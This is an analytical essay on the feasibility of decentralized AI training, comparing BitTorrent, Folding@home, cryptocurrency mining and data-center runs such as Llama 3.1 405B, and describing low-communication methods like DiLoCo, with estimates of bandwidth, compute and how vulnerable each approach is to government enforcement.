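BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, is an even better test of whether low bandwidth is what protects a network. Sandvine, which sells equipment for managing internet traffic, estimated in 2018 that file sharing, nearly all of it through BitTorrent, made up about 22% of the data uploaded worldwide.

To share a file, the publisher's software divides it into pieces and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each one. It puts the hashes in a small description of the file, called a torrent. Anyone with the torrent can find others sharing the file, request different pieces from many of them at once, and pass on the pieces already received. The group of people sharing a file is called a swarm.

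A 100-gigabyte file splits into 25,000 pieces of 4 megabytes each, which can arrive in any order and from anyone. If a piece arrives damaged, or a malicious participant has altered it, its hash does not match, so the software discards it and downloads those 4 megabytes again from someone else. If the downloader's connection fails for a week, the pieces already on disk remain valid.

Losing participants does little harm as long as the swarm has spare copies. If ten people hold a piece and each is online half the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is online at any moment is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If none is, the downloader can wait. Files that few people want are more vulnerable, because once the last person with a copy of some piece leaves for good, nobody else can complete the download.

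In ordinary training, by contrast, each added machine makes a delay more likely. If a step needs results from all of 100 machines, and each has a 99% chance of delivering on time, only 37% of steps finish on time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Engineers can let the group proceed without the late machines, but Pluralis found that this works only up to a point. Unlike a late piece of a film, a late gradient is less useful than a punctual one, because it describes how to improve a version of the model that the other machines have already replaced.

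How fragile a network is depends not only on how much traffic it carries but also on how soon the data must arrive and how many machines have to wait for it. Tor has to be reasonably quick because people are waiting for web pages, but a slow relay delays only the users whose paths run through it. BitTorrent moves far more data per user, but its downloads can tolerate long delays.

BitTorrent users can also accept data from strangers because the publisher hashes every piece before sharing begins, and users can check what they receive against those hashes. Nobody has a list of correct gradients before a training run, since computing them is part of training. A coordinator can check a contributor by repeating some of the calculations, but this takes more computing than checking a hash.

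Governments and copyright owners have mostly attacked the websites that list torrents. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, in 2006, but the site was back within three days. British courts later ordered internet providers to block it. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2015) found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not push British users toward legal services, but that blocking 19 major piracy sites in 2013 raised their use of paid streaming by about 12%. Broader enforcement seems to reduce piracy without ending it, as with Bitcoin mining in China.

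### Finished models as files

BitTorrent's record applies directly to one part of AI, the sharing of trained models. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, which can be stored in ordinary files and shared by torrent like any other data.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of all four models, roughly 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded. Within days, hobbyists had compressed the smallest model enough to run it on a laptop.

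Some developers then used BitTorrent for official releases. The French company Mistral AI published its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on social media, and released a larger model, Mixtral, the same way that December. In March 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI released the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 by torrent. For these companies BitTorrent was a cheap way to distribute very large files, and censorship resistance was at most a side benefit.

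But copying a model is a much smaller job than training it. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters and takes up about 130 gigabytes, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in under five hours. Meta trained it on 2,048 Nvidia A100 accelerators for about three weeks.

The difference in communication is even larger. Meta trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took about 350,000 steps. At the earlier estimate of 8 bytes per parameter per exchange for ordinary training, each replica would move about 520 gigabytes per step, four times the size of the finished file. Over the same home connection, one exchange would take 19 hours and the whole run about 770 years. Low-communication training, which projects such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have used, greatly reduces this total, but replicas still have to exchange data during the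 run.

A ban on large training runs would leave existing open models in circulation, and a ban on sharing those models would meet the same difficulties that copyright owners have had in stopping people from sharing films. A BitTorrent swarm can keep a model available for as long as people want it, but it cannot produce a better one. Anyone who wants to improve a downloaded model can start from its weights instead of repeating the original training. Small adjustments may need only one graphics card, while another long stage of pretraining requires many accelerators that regularly exchange data.

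## Folding@home and the size of the hardware pool

Anyone who wants to train a large model outside the big data centers must gather accelerators from many owners. The biggest pool of computers that volunteers have ever lent to one project belonged to Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move to help researchers find new drugs. At its peak in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, its theoretical speed exceeded that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Its history helps show how much hardware volunteers will lend, and for how long, but it offers little evidence about surviving a hostile government, because no state tried to stop it and American science agencies helped pay for it.

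### How Folding@home divides a simulation

A protein simulation calculates each moment from the one before, so the parts of a single long simulation can't run in parallel. Folding@home's researchers instead run many short simulations from different starting shapes and combine the results statistically into a map of the shapes a protein can take and how likely it is to move from one to another.

Each short simulation, or work unit, is independent of the others. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021) that a volunteer's machine contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit. In between, it computes for tens of minutes to a few days. If the machine never reports back, the server eventually gives the same unit to someone else.

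This work is embarrassingly parallel, and it easily passes Gray's test for distant computing. A graphics card running at 1.67 trillion operations per second, the cautious average that Zimmerman and colleagues assume, performs about 1.4 × 10^17 operations in a day. Even if it sent back a gigabyte of results for that day's work, it would perform about 140 million operations per byte, more than a thousand times Gray's strictest threshold.

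The researchers ran some of the sequential work on Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of volunteers' computers. To find good starting shapes for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, they ran 22 rounds of simulations, choosing each round's starting points from the results so far. The rounds covered about 19 microseconds of the protein's motion. Volunteers then simulated more than 1,000 microseconds from the shapes the researchers had selected. In ordinary AI training, every step depends on the last, so there is no small sequential part to do first.

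### The 2020 peak and the decline

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic and more than a million less than three months later. Its servers could not keep up. Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) reports that demand for work units rose about twentyfold and left many volunteers' computers idle. The project could not use most of its grants to buy servers. It also needed experts to prepare the work units and interpret the results.

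According to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*, companies including Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Oracle helped expand Folding@home's servers. Like Pluralis's Authorizer, these servers were a central point that a government could have attacked.

Folding@home's own statistics show a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. This figure overstates the computing power available at any one time because it includes every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) points out that these machines were not all online at once.

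Folding@home reported its computing power in "x86 FLOPS", named after a common type of processor. This figure estimates how many operations an ordinary processor would have needed for the same calculations. Folding@home's *FLOPS* counts an exponential as 20 operations on an ordinary processor but only one on a graphics card. A volunteer posting in the forum thread *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020) gave the total as 2.36 × 10^18 x86 operations per second, about twice the 1.18 × 10^18 that the hardware actually performed, known as native FLOPs.

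Zimmerman and colleagues counted more strictly. They included only machines active within a three-day window, about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, and assumed that each was slower than hardware on sale before 2015. Their total was 1.01 × 10^18 x86 FLOP per second. Kryś and colleagues calculated that the graphics cards supplied about 94% of it. Under the same assumptions, the total is about 5.3 × 10^17 native FLOP per second.

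The decline began almost immediately. Volunteers in another forum thread, *Over 2 exaflops!*, saw the total reach 2.6 × 10^18 and then fall to 2.19 × 10^18, which one of them blamed on warmer weather. By October 2025 the total was 2.5 × 10^16, about 1% of the official peak and well below the roughly 9 × 10^16 of late 2019. Volunteers pay for their own electricity, and a 200-watt graphics card running around the clock uses 144 kilowatt-hours a month. Hundreds of thousands of people accepted that cost because of the pandemic, but most soon stopped.

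### What the same machines could have trained

Epoch AI uses the official peak to estimate how large a training run volunteers could support. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is similar to the computing used to train GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best models of 2023 and early 2024. But about 6,000 H100s, each running at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second, could do the same amount of work, so the largest volunteer network in history was equivalent to one fairly modest AI cluster.

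Even this comparison overstates what the volunteers' machines could do, and Kryś and colleagues warn against translating Folding@home's raw speed directly into AI training. Training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which count the same on both kinds of hardware, so the extra credit for exponentials should be left out. Counting only native operations lowers the estimate to about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^24 with the stricter count of machines.

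Memory is a harder limit. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory could therefore hold at most 500 million parameters, with no room left for the training data. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent decentralized methods still have to train the entire model on each node. Adding memory is expensive, since ultra-fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues.

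Pluralis avoids this limit by splitting the model between machines, which then have to communicate more often. Communication takes up a smaller share of each machine's time as models grow, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation.

Low-communication methods reduce the delays from slow links, but each operation improves the model less as the number of replicas grows. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation from experiments with up to eight replicas, that a run with 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run. At that ratio, Folding@home's 1 × 10^25 native FLOP would be equivalent to less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP of centralized training.

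Folding@home's simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which recent graphics cards process much faster. Many cards in the 2020 pool lacked the circuits for this, but more cards in a new pool would have them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, can perform about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 280,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Folding@home. However, few volunteers own a card this expensive, and the problems with memory and slow links would remain.

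### What payment can assemble

Long concedes that volunteers alone cannot match centralized training, and expects payment to close the gap. As evidence, he compares the power used by Bitcoin mining with that of Meta's AI chips. He uses watts because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic and so can't be measured in FLOP per second. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Bitcoin mining averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, give or take about six. On these figures, a network that people joined for payment used about 70 times as much power as one of the biggest centrally owned collections of AI chips would.

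The 0.24 gigawatts covers only the chips. Including the rest of their servers raises the figure to about 0.44 gigawatts and lowers the ratio to about 40. Long also compares one company with a worldwide network. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. At 700 watts per H100, these would draw about 11 gigawatts, although newer chips need less power for the same computing. By this measure, worldwide AI computing had become roughly as large as Bitcoin mining.

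Watts are also a poor measure of investment, because mining equipment costs much less per watt than AI equipment. Epoch AI's comparison in dollars relies on figures from the mining company IREN, which estimated in late 2024 that adding an exahash per second would cost about $30 million, including nearly $19 million for mining machines and about $11 million for sites and electrical equipment. At that rate, building the whole network of about 943 exahashes per second would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

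On IREN's assumptions, Bitcoin mining costs about $2 per watt. AI computing costs about $30 per watt, so the money that buys about 14 gigawatts of mining would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data center. By this measure, the Bitcoin network represents only a little more than twice the investment in Meta's 350,000 H100s.

Because mining chips only compute hashes, about $18 billion of the $28 billion would be useless for training. The sites and power connections are more useful, but an owner who converts a site to AI can rent it to a large AI company, so a decentralized network would have to offer better terms.

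Ethereum, another digital currency that Long mentions, is a closer precedent because its miners mostly used graphics cards until the network stopped using mining in 2022. At its peak that year, the network computed about 10^15 hashes per second. A good gaming card computed about 60 million per second, which implies more than ten million cards. Payment can therefore attract far more general-purpose hardware than Folding@home did, though these cards had the limited memory of gaming cards and mining required little communication between them.

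Miners on both networks could also sell their coins immediately. Long would instead pay contributors with a share in the model, which has value only if people will pay to use the model through the network. He therefore requires that nobody be able to extract the complete model, because anyone who did could run it more cheaply in a data center. But then nobody would have a complete copy if the network failed, so his design loses the main advantage of sharing models by BitTorrent.

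### How far the pools fall short

The largest decentralized pretraining runs Epoch AI found in December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what it estimates for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The largest active decentralized network was Templar, run by the company Covenant AI, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The table compares Templar with other pools over a hundred days. The chips in the fourth row run at the combined speed of 157,000 H100s, each doing 400 trillion operations per second.

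| Pool | FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home in 2020, strict native count | 5.3 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Folding@home in 2020, official x86 count | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1% of the world's AI chips, late 2025 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, late 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |

The fourth row is the most encouraging for advocates of decentralized training. Ignoring the losses from slow links, one percent of the world's AI chips could have matched the computing power used to train Grok 4, and Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of the world's chips may sit idle for long periods. But it doubts that decentralized projects could obtain more than a fraction of this capacity. The leading AI companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient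 data centers.

Those data centers have kept growing. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had a capacity of 350 megawatts at the time of an earlier Epoch AI analysis of AI's power needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for computing equipment by September 2026. That is enough to run about 750,000 H100s with their servers, or considerably more computing with newer chips.

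The world's stock of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach nearly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This growth would give decentralized projects more spare capacity to draw on, but it would also raise the standard they have to match.

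Decentralized training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralized runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early projects were tiny, which makes fast growth easier. In one, 40 volunteers trained a model with 72.5 million parameters in 22 days.

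Epoch AI expects the rapid growth to last another three to six years, because Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Folding@home supports little of that range. Templar already had more than a third of Folding@home's official peak speed in late 2025, so another volunteer effort on the same scale would be less than three times as fast as Templar. Most of the projected growth depends on attracting money on Bitcoin's scale. Epoch AI forecasts that decentralized training will not catch up this decade, though it might still produce large open models that are not too far behind the best.

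The decentralized runs of 2026 make catching up look harder. 20-fold growth would have raised the decentralized record to about 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, but Pluralis's Agora run used about 2.6 × 10^22, and Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained on Templar, used roughly 5 × 10^23. If the largest centralized runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, they would now be at about 5 × 10^27. Unless someone has completed a much larger decentralized run, the gap is probably closer to 10,000-fold than to 1,000-fold.

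Meanwhile, new volunteer projects are still starting from almost nothing. One of them, CrowdGPT, has published a model for participants to train together on their own computers. According to CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the model has about 658 million parameters, all still set to random values. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming card. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size needs about 13 billion tokens of training text, which takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP to process. A single H100 could do that in about a day and a half.

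## Llama 3.1 405B: a conventional run in one cluster

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on as many as 16,384 H100s in one building, and released it in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training in far more detail than AI companies usually give about their largest runs. Developers still divide large models among chips in much the same way, so the paper remains a good guide to what ordinary training requires, even though xAI's Grok 4 took more than ten times as much computation a year later.

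A government would have found this run much easier to stop than Bitcoin. It had one owner and one site, and its chips alone could draw more than 11 megawatts.

### How 16,384 chips share the work

The model is too big to train on any single chip. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Newer chips have more memory, but models have grown too. Wojdyla (2026) calculates in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that a 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 tebibytes, while an Nvidia B200 has 185 gibibytes.

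For most of the run, Meta spread each replica of the model over 128 H100s and trained 128 replicas at once. This combined three kinds of parallelism:

8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384 H100s

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which process text one after another, and most of the work in a layer is multiplication by large tables of parameters. Each of the eight chips in a server holds an eighth of every table and computes part of the result. The chips must combine their parts before they can continue. In the standard design, they do this twice per layer while the model makes its predictions and twice more per layer during backpropagation.

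Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different servers, 16 for each replica. Each server passes its results to the next one, as on an assembly line, and later receives the corrections from backpropagation in return. The last server has nothing to do until the first passage of text reaches it, and the first server runs out of work before the last one finishes. Meta gives the idle time, relative to the time spent computing, as:

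(stages − 1) / (blocks of layers per server × pieces of work)

With 16 stages, 16 pieces of work and one block of layers per server, the idle time would be 15/16 of the computing time. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each server several smaller blocks from different parts of the model. Eight blocks per server, for example, would cut it to 15/128 of the computing time, or about 12%, but the servers would send eight times as many messages.

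Data parallelism divides each batch among replicas, which combine their gradients after every step. In the main phase, a batch contained about 16 million tokens, and each replica processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens. Meta used a fourth method, context parallelism, only in a late phase, to split much longer passages among several chips.

### What travels over which link

Inside a server, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Between servers, each chip has a network link of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's communication software, puts NVLink at about eight times the speed of the network, or roughly 400 gigabytes per second. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second is nearly 7,000 times slower than the network link and more than 50,000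 times slower than NVLink.

The model's published dimensions allow a rough estimate of the traffic. Each token travels between layers as 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so a passage of 8,192 tokens takes up about 268 megabytes. When eight chips split the passage to send it to the next server, each sends about 34 megabytes, in line with the "tens of MB" that Si and colleagues give for pipeline messages. For data parallelism, each chip handles about 3.2 billion parameters and sends four bytes per parameter for the gradient and two more for the updated value.

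| Parallelism | What a chip sends | How often | Data per step | Time over its cluster link | Time over a home connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer for each passage | 240 GB | 0.6 seconds (NVLink) | 9 hours |
| Pipeline | Results and corrections between blocks of layers | Once each way per block for each passage | At least 1 GB | 0.02 seconds (network) | At least 2 minutes |
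| Data | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per step | 19 GB | 0.4 seconds (network) | 42 minutes |

A whole step took only about six seconds. It required about 4.1 × 10^19 operations (six per parameter per token), and each of the 16,384 chips performed about 400 trillion per second. The last column assumes that every chip has its own home connection. If all 128 chips of a replica shared one connection, the gradients and updated parameters alone would take almost four days to transfer.

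Even on Meta's network, tensor traffic would take nearly five seconds per step, and the chips often have to wait for it. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training on more than 10,000 chips, therefore recommends keeping tensor parallelism inside one server. Data parallelism also moves a lot of data, but chips can send some gradients while still computing others, so Meta let this traffic travel the farthest.

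Even with these links, the chips reached only 41% of their peak arithmetic speed, which is Meta's measure of utilization. With half as many chips, the figure was 43%. Meta kept the total batch size the same, so doubling the number of replicas halved the text each one processed per step.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so Llama 3.1 405B's steps, about 1.1 million of them, had to run one after another. At full speed, the cluster would take about 67 days to perform the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

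Every replica has to finish its part of a step before the model can be updated. If one chip takes seven seconds instead of six, the other 16,383 each wait an extra second, which wastes about four and a half chip-hours in total. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others and was hard to identify because it often looked like slow communication. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), which models the performance of large clusters, describes this communication as tightly coupled and warns that one bad link in a critical place can noticeably slow the whole system.

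Because the chips work in step, the data center's power consumption can change by tens of megawatts at once when they all pause for a checkpoint or to exchange data, or when the job starts or stops. Meta describes these swings as a strain on the grid. They could also help a grid operator distinguish a large training run from a Bitcoin mine, whose demand is steady.

### 419 failures in 54 days

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the run, but the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faulty chip memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches or cables caused 35.

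The hardware was fairly reliable, averaging about one unexpected interruption per chip every six years, counting faults in the surrounding servers, network and software. But the run depended on 16,384 chips at once, and the failure of any one could force the whole job to restart. Home computers would make this far worse. If each of 16,384 machines dropped out once a day, the run would lose one about every five seconds, which is less time than a training step took.

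Checkpoints limited how much work was lost in each failure. Each chip periodically saved its part of the training state, at most 4 gigabytes, to a storage system that could take in 2 terabytes per second. Saving that much from every chip would have taken about half a minute. After a failure, the job restarted from the latest checkpoint, and people had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days.

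Meta reports that the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The average interruption therefore took up at most about 17 minutes, including the time to restart and to redo the work done since the last checkpoint. If there had been no checkpoints, the run would have had to go 67 days without a failure, which was practically impossible.

After a raid on the building, Meta would need another cluster to continue from a checkpoint. A single replica's 128 H100s would take more than 20 years to do the whole training run, and even that group would be eight times the registration threshold in MIRI's proposed international agreement.

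Restarting the whole job after each failure wastes more time on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's jobs with about 32,000 chips still spent 95% to 97% of their time on useful training. With 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training.

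They restart only the replica that contains the failed chip while the others keep training. The returning replica copies the current parameters from a working one during a step, contributes a gradient of zeros to that step, and then rejoins training. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise useful time to 80%. In experiments with 256 chips, they found no significant harm to the model.

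This makes a run more tolerant of losing machines, but each replica contains thousands of chips and runs in a single data center building. One failed chip still takes its whole replica offline, and the surviving replicas rely on a central service to determine which of them are healthy.

### The same procedure over home connections

Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years comes from applying ordinary data parallelism to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The calculation assumes that each participant trains a full replica of the 671-billion-parameter model and exchanges complete 32-bit gradients after every batch. Each participant sends and then receives the data at 60 megabits per second:

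2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The batch size is realistic. *ByteScale* (2025), which describes training on more than 12,000 chips, reports that batches of 30 to 80 million tokens are common on clusters of about 10,000 chips. With Meta's batch size of 16 million tokens, the run would need almost four times as many updates and take about 20,000 years.

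This estimate counts only the time for sending data, so faster chips or more participants would not shorten it. It also leaves out memory, although each participant would need nearly 11 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. But some of its assumptions are easy to improve on. Sending and receiving at the same time would halve the total, and 16-bit gradients would halve it again, to about 1,300 years. Gigabit connections would reduce that to about 80 years.

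To finish in 100 days under Epoch AI's original assumptions, the participants could make only 12 exchanges instead of 235,000. That would mean cutting traffic about 20,000-fold, which is why decentralized projects rely on low-communication training.

A cluster avoids the problem partly by using many fast links at once. Over a single 400-gigabit link, each exchange in Epoch AI's example would take under two minutes, but all 235,000 would take about 290 days. With 128 such links per replica, as in Meta's run, the exchanges would take a little over two days in total.

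### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta chose this design because it made training more stable. According to NVIDIA, developers of the most advanced models have since converged on another design, called mixture of experts. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

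This saves a great deal of computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 10^25 operations. That is roughly a quarter of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters. It is also close to what the decentralized network Templar could have supplied in 100 days in late 2025, if computing power were the only obstacle.

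But mixture-of-experts models need more communication for each unit of computing. Training eventually updates all the experts, so the size of the gradient exchange depends on the total number of parameters, while the computation depends only on the number used per token. For a dense model with a batch of *b* tokens per replica, the ratio was 0.75*b* operations per byte. For a mixture-of-experts model it becomes:

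0.75*b* × (parameters used per token / total parameters)

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fraction in brackets is about 3%. An H100 on a home connection would need to process about 2.3 billion tokens between exchanges to spend half its time computing, compared with about 71 million for a dense model.

Tokens must also travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results must return, layer after layer. In DeepSeek-V3, this took about as long as the computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's engineers hid the delay by sending data for one group of tokens while the chips worked on another. They also limited each token to experts on four servers, because the network was about three times slower than the links within a server.

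DeepSeek calculates that, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chips can fully hide this traffic if they perform no more than 6,144 operations for each byte the link can carry. That is below Gray's break-even point of 10,000 instructions per byte, though operations and instructions are not quite the same. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second would need about 65 gigabytes per second for the experts' traffic alone. A 60-megabit home connection could keep it busy about 0.01% of the time.

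Even inside a cluster, communication slows training noticeably. The cloud company Nebius and the developers of PyTorch, an AI software library, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s and changed only the software that carries tokens between experts. Training sped up by 32%, so communication and its side effects must have taken up about a quarter of the time or more before the change.

Dividing a model into experts might also help decentralized training. Epoch AI describes two research projects, Learning@home and SPES, that place different experts on different participants' machines, so each participant needs less memory.

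### A trillion parameters on a public machine

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The group is using JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of research projects share.

*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the group's preparatory experiments with a mixture-of-experts model that has 952 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. One replica of the model occupies 384 Nvidia GH200s in 96 servers. Each chip can send about 150 gigabytes per second to other chips in its server, but only about 25 gigabytes per second to other servers.

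At first each chip processed only 90 tokens per second. The engineers raised this to about 1,300, partly by removing most of the communication needed to calculate updates and partly by using memory better. At that speed a chip performs about 260 trillion useful operations per second, which is good for JUPITER, a machine not built specifically for AI. The experiments show the hardware can train a model of this size at a practical speed, but EUROPA has not yet reported a finished model.

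JUPITER's links between servers are half as fast as those in Meta's 2024 cluster but more than 3,000 times faster than a 60-megabit home connection. EUROPA does not need to rent a cluster from a cloud company, but it depends on the governments that paid for the supercomputer and decide who may use it.

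## DiLoCo and training across separate data centers

Ordinary training needs network links that are hard to build between distant sites. But the largest AI companies now want to train across several sites, because one site can no longer supply enough electricity and cooling. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators across regions.

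Another approach is to change the training procedure so that the sites need to send less data. The best-known example is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo trains several replicas of a model at once, each on its own group of chips. A group can be a whole data center, and the chips inside it divide the work in the ordinary way. Training repeats this cycle:

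1. All *M* replicas start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each replica takes *H* training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts the parameters it ended with from those it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to calculate new shared parameters, and every replica copies them.

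The simplest outer update would be θ_new = θ_old − Δ, which just averages the replicas' parameters. DiLoCo adds momentum. It keeps a running total *v* of past pseudo-gradients, in which older ones gradually fade, and moves partly in that direction:

*v*_new = μ*v*_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η(Δ + μ*v*_new)

Here μ sets how slowly old pseudo-gradients fade, and η sets the step size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rule, known as Nesterov momentum, produces a much better model than plain averaging.

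Because the replicas exchange data once every *H* steps instead of after every step, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains for 10,000 steps over links of 1 gigabit per second. At 8 bytes per parameter, ordinary training moves 80 gigabytes per replica at each step, which takes almost 11 minutes. Over the whole run, that adds up to 800 terabytes per replica and 74 days of communication. With *H* = 500, the replicas exchange data only 20 times, which moves 1.6 terabytes per replica in about three and a half hours.

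Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Training a very large model on home connections would still take too long. Epoch AI calculated 5,000 years for a 671-billion-parameter model, and exchanging only every 500 steps would cut that to about 10 years.

### Spreading out the traffic

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. After 500 steps with no communication, every replica has to send its whole pseudo-gradient at once, and its chips sit idle during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the network once every *H* steps, but the traffic is spread much more evenly.

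The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its version of the fragment, takes a few more training steps, and then receives the shared version, which by then is slightly out of date. The developers found that this made little difference to the model as long as the delay was short.

Google's 2026 experiments used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the network at every step. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 12-billion-parameter model is 24 gigabytes and an average fragment is 1 gigabyte. Over a 2-gigabit-per-second link, the fragment takes four seconds to send, compared with 96 seconds for the full copy.

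Streaming DiLoCo also compresses each number in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that the combination needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. Other variants, such as SparseLoCo, compress the updates further by leaving out most of their entries.

In tests by Douillard and colleagues on a 2-billion-parameter model, rounding from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but the error rose by 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit.

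### What more replicas cost

Drift between replicas becomes a bigger problem as their number grows. Douillard and colleagues found that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are almost perpendicular. The average of *M* perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√*M* as long as each of them, so the averaged update is about 35% as long as a single replica's with 8 replicas and 25% with 16.

Their remedy is to average the lengths and directions separately and then combine the two. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, applying this to most of the model raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. But the image score was still below the 37.6 they got with 8 replicas.

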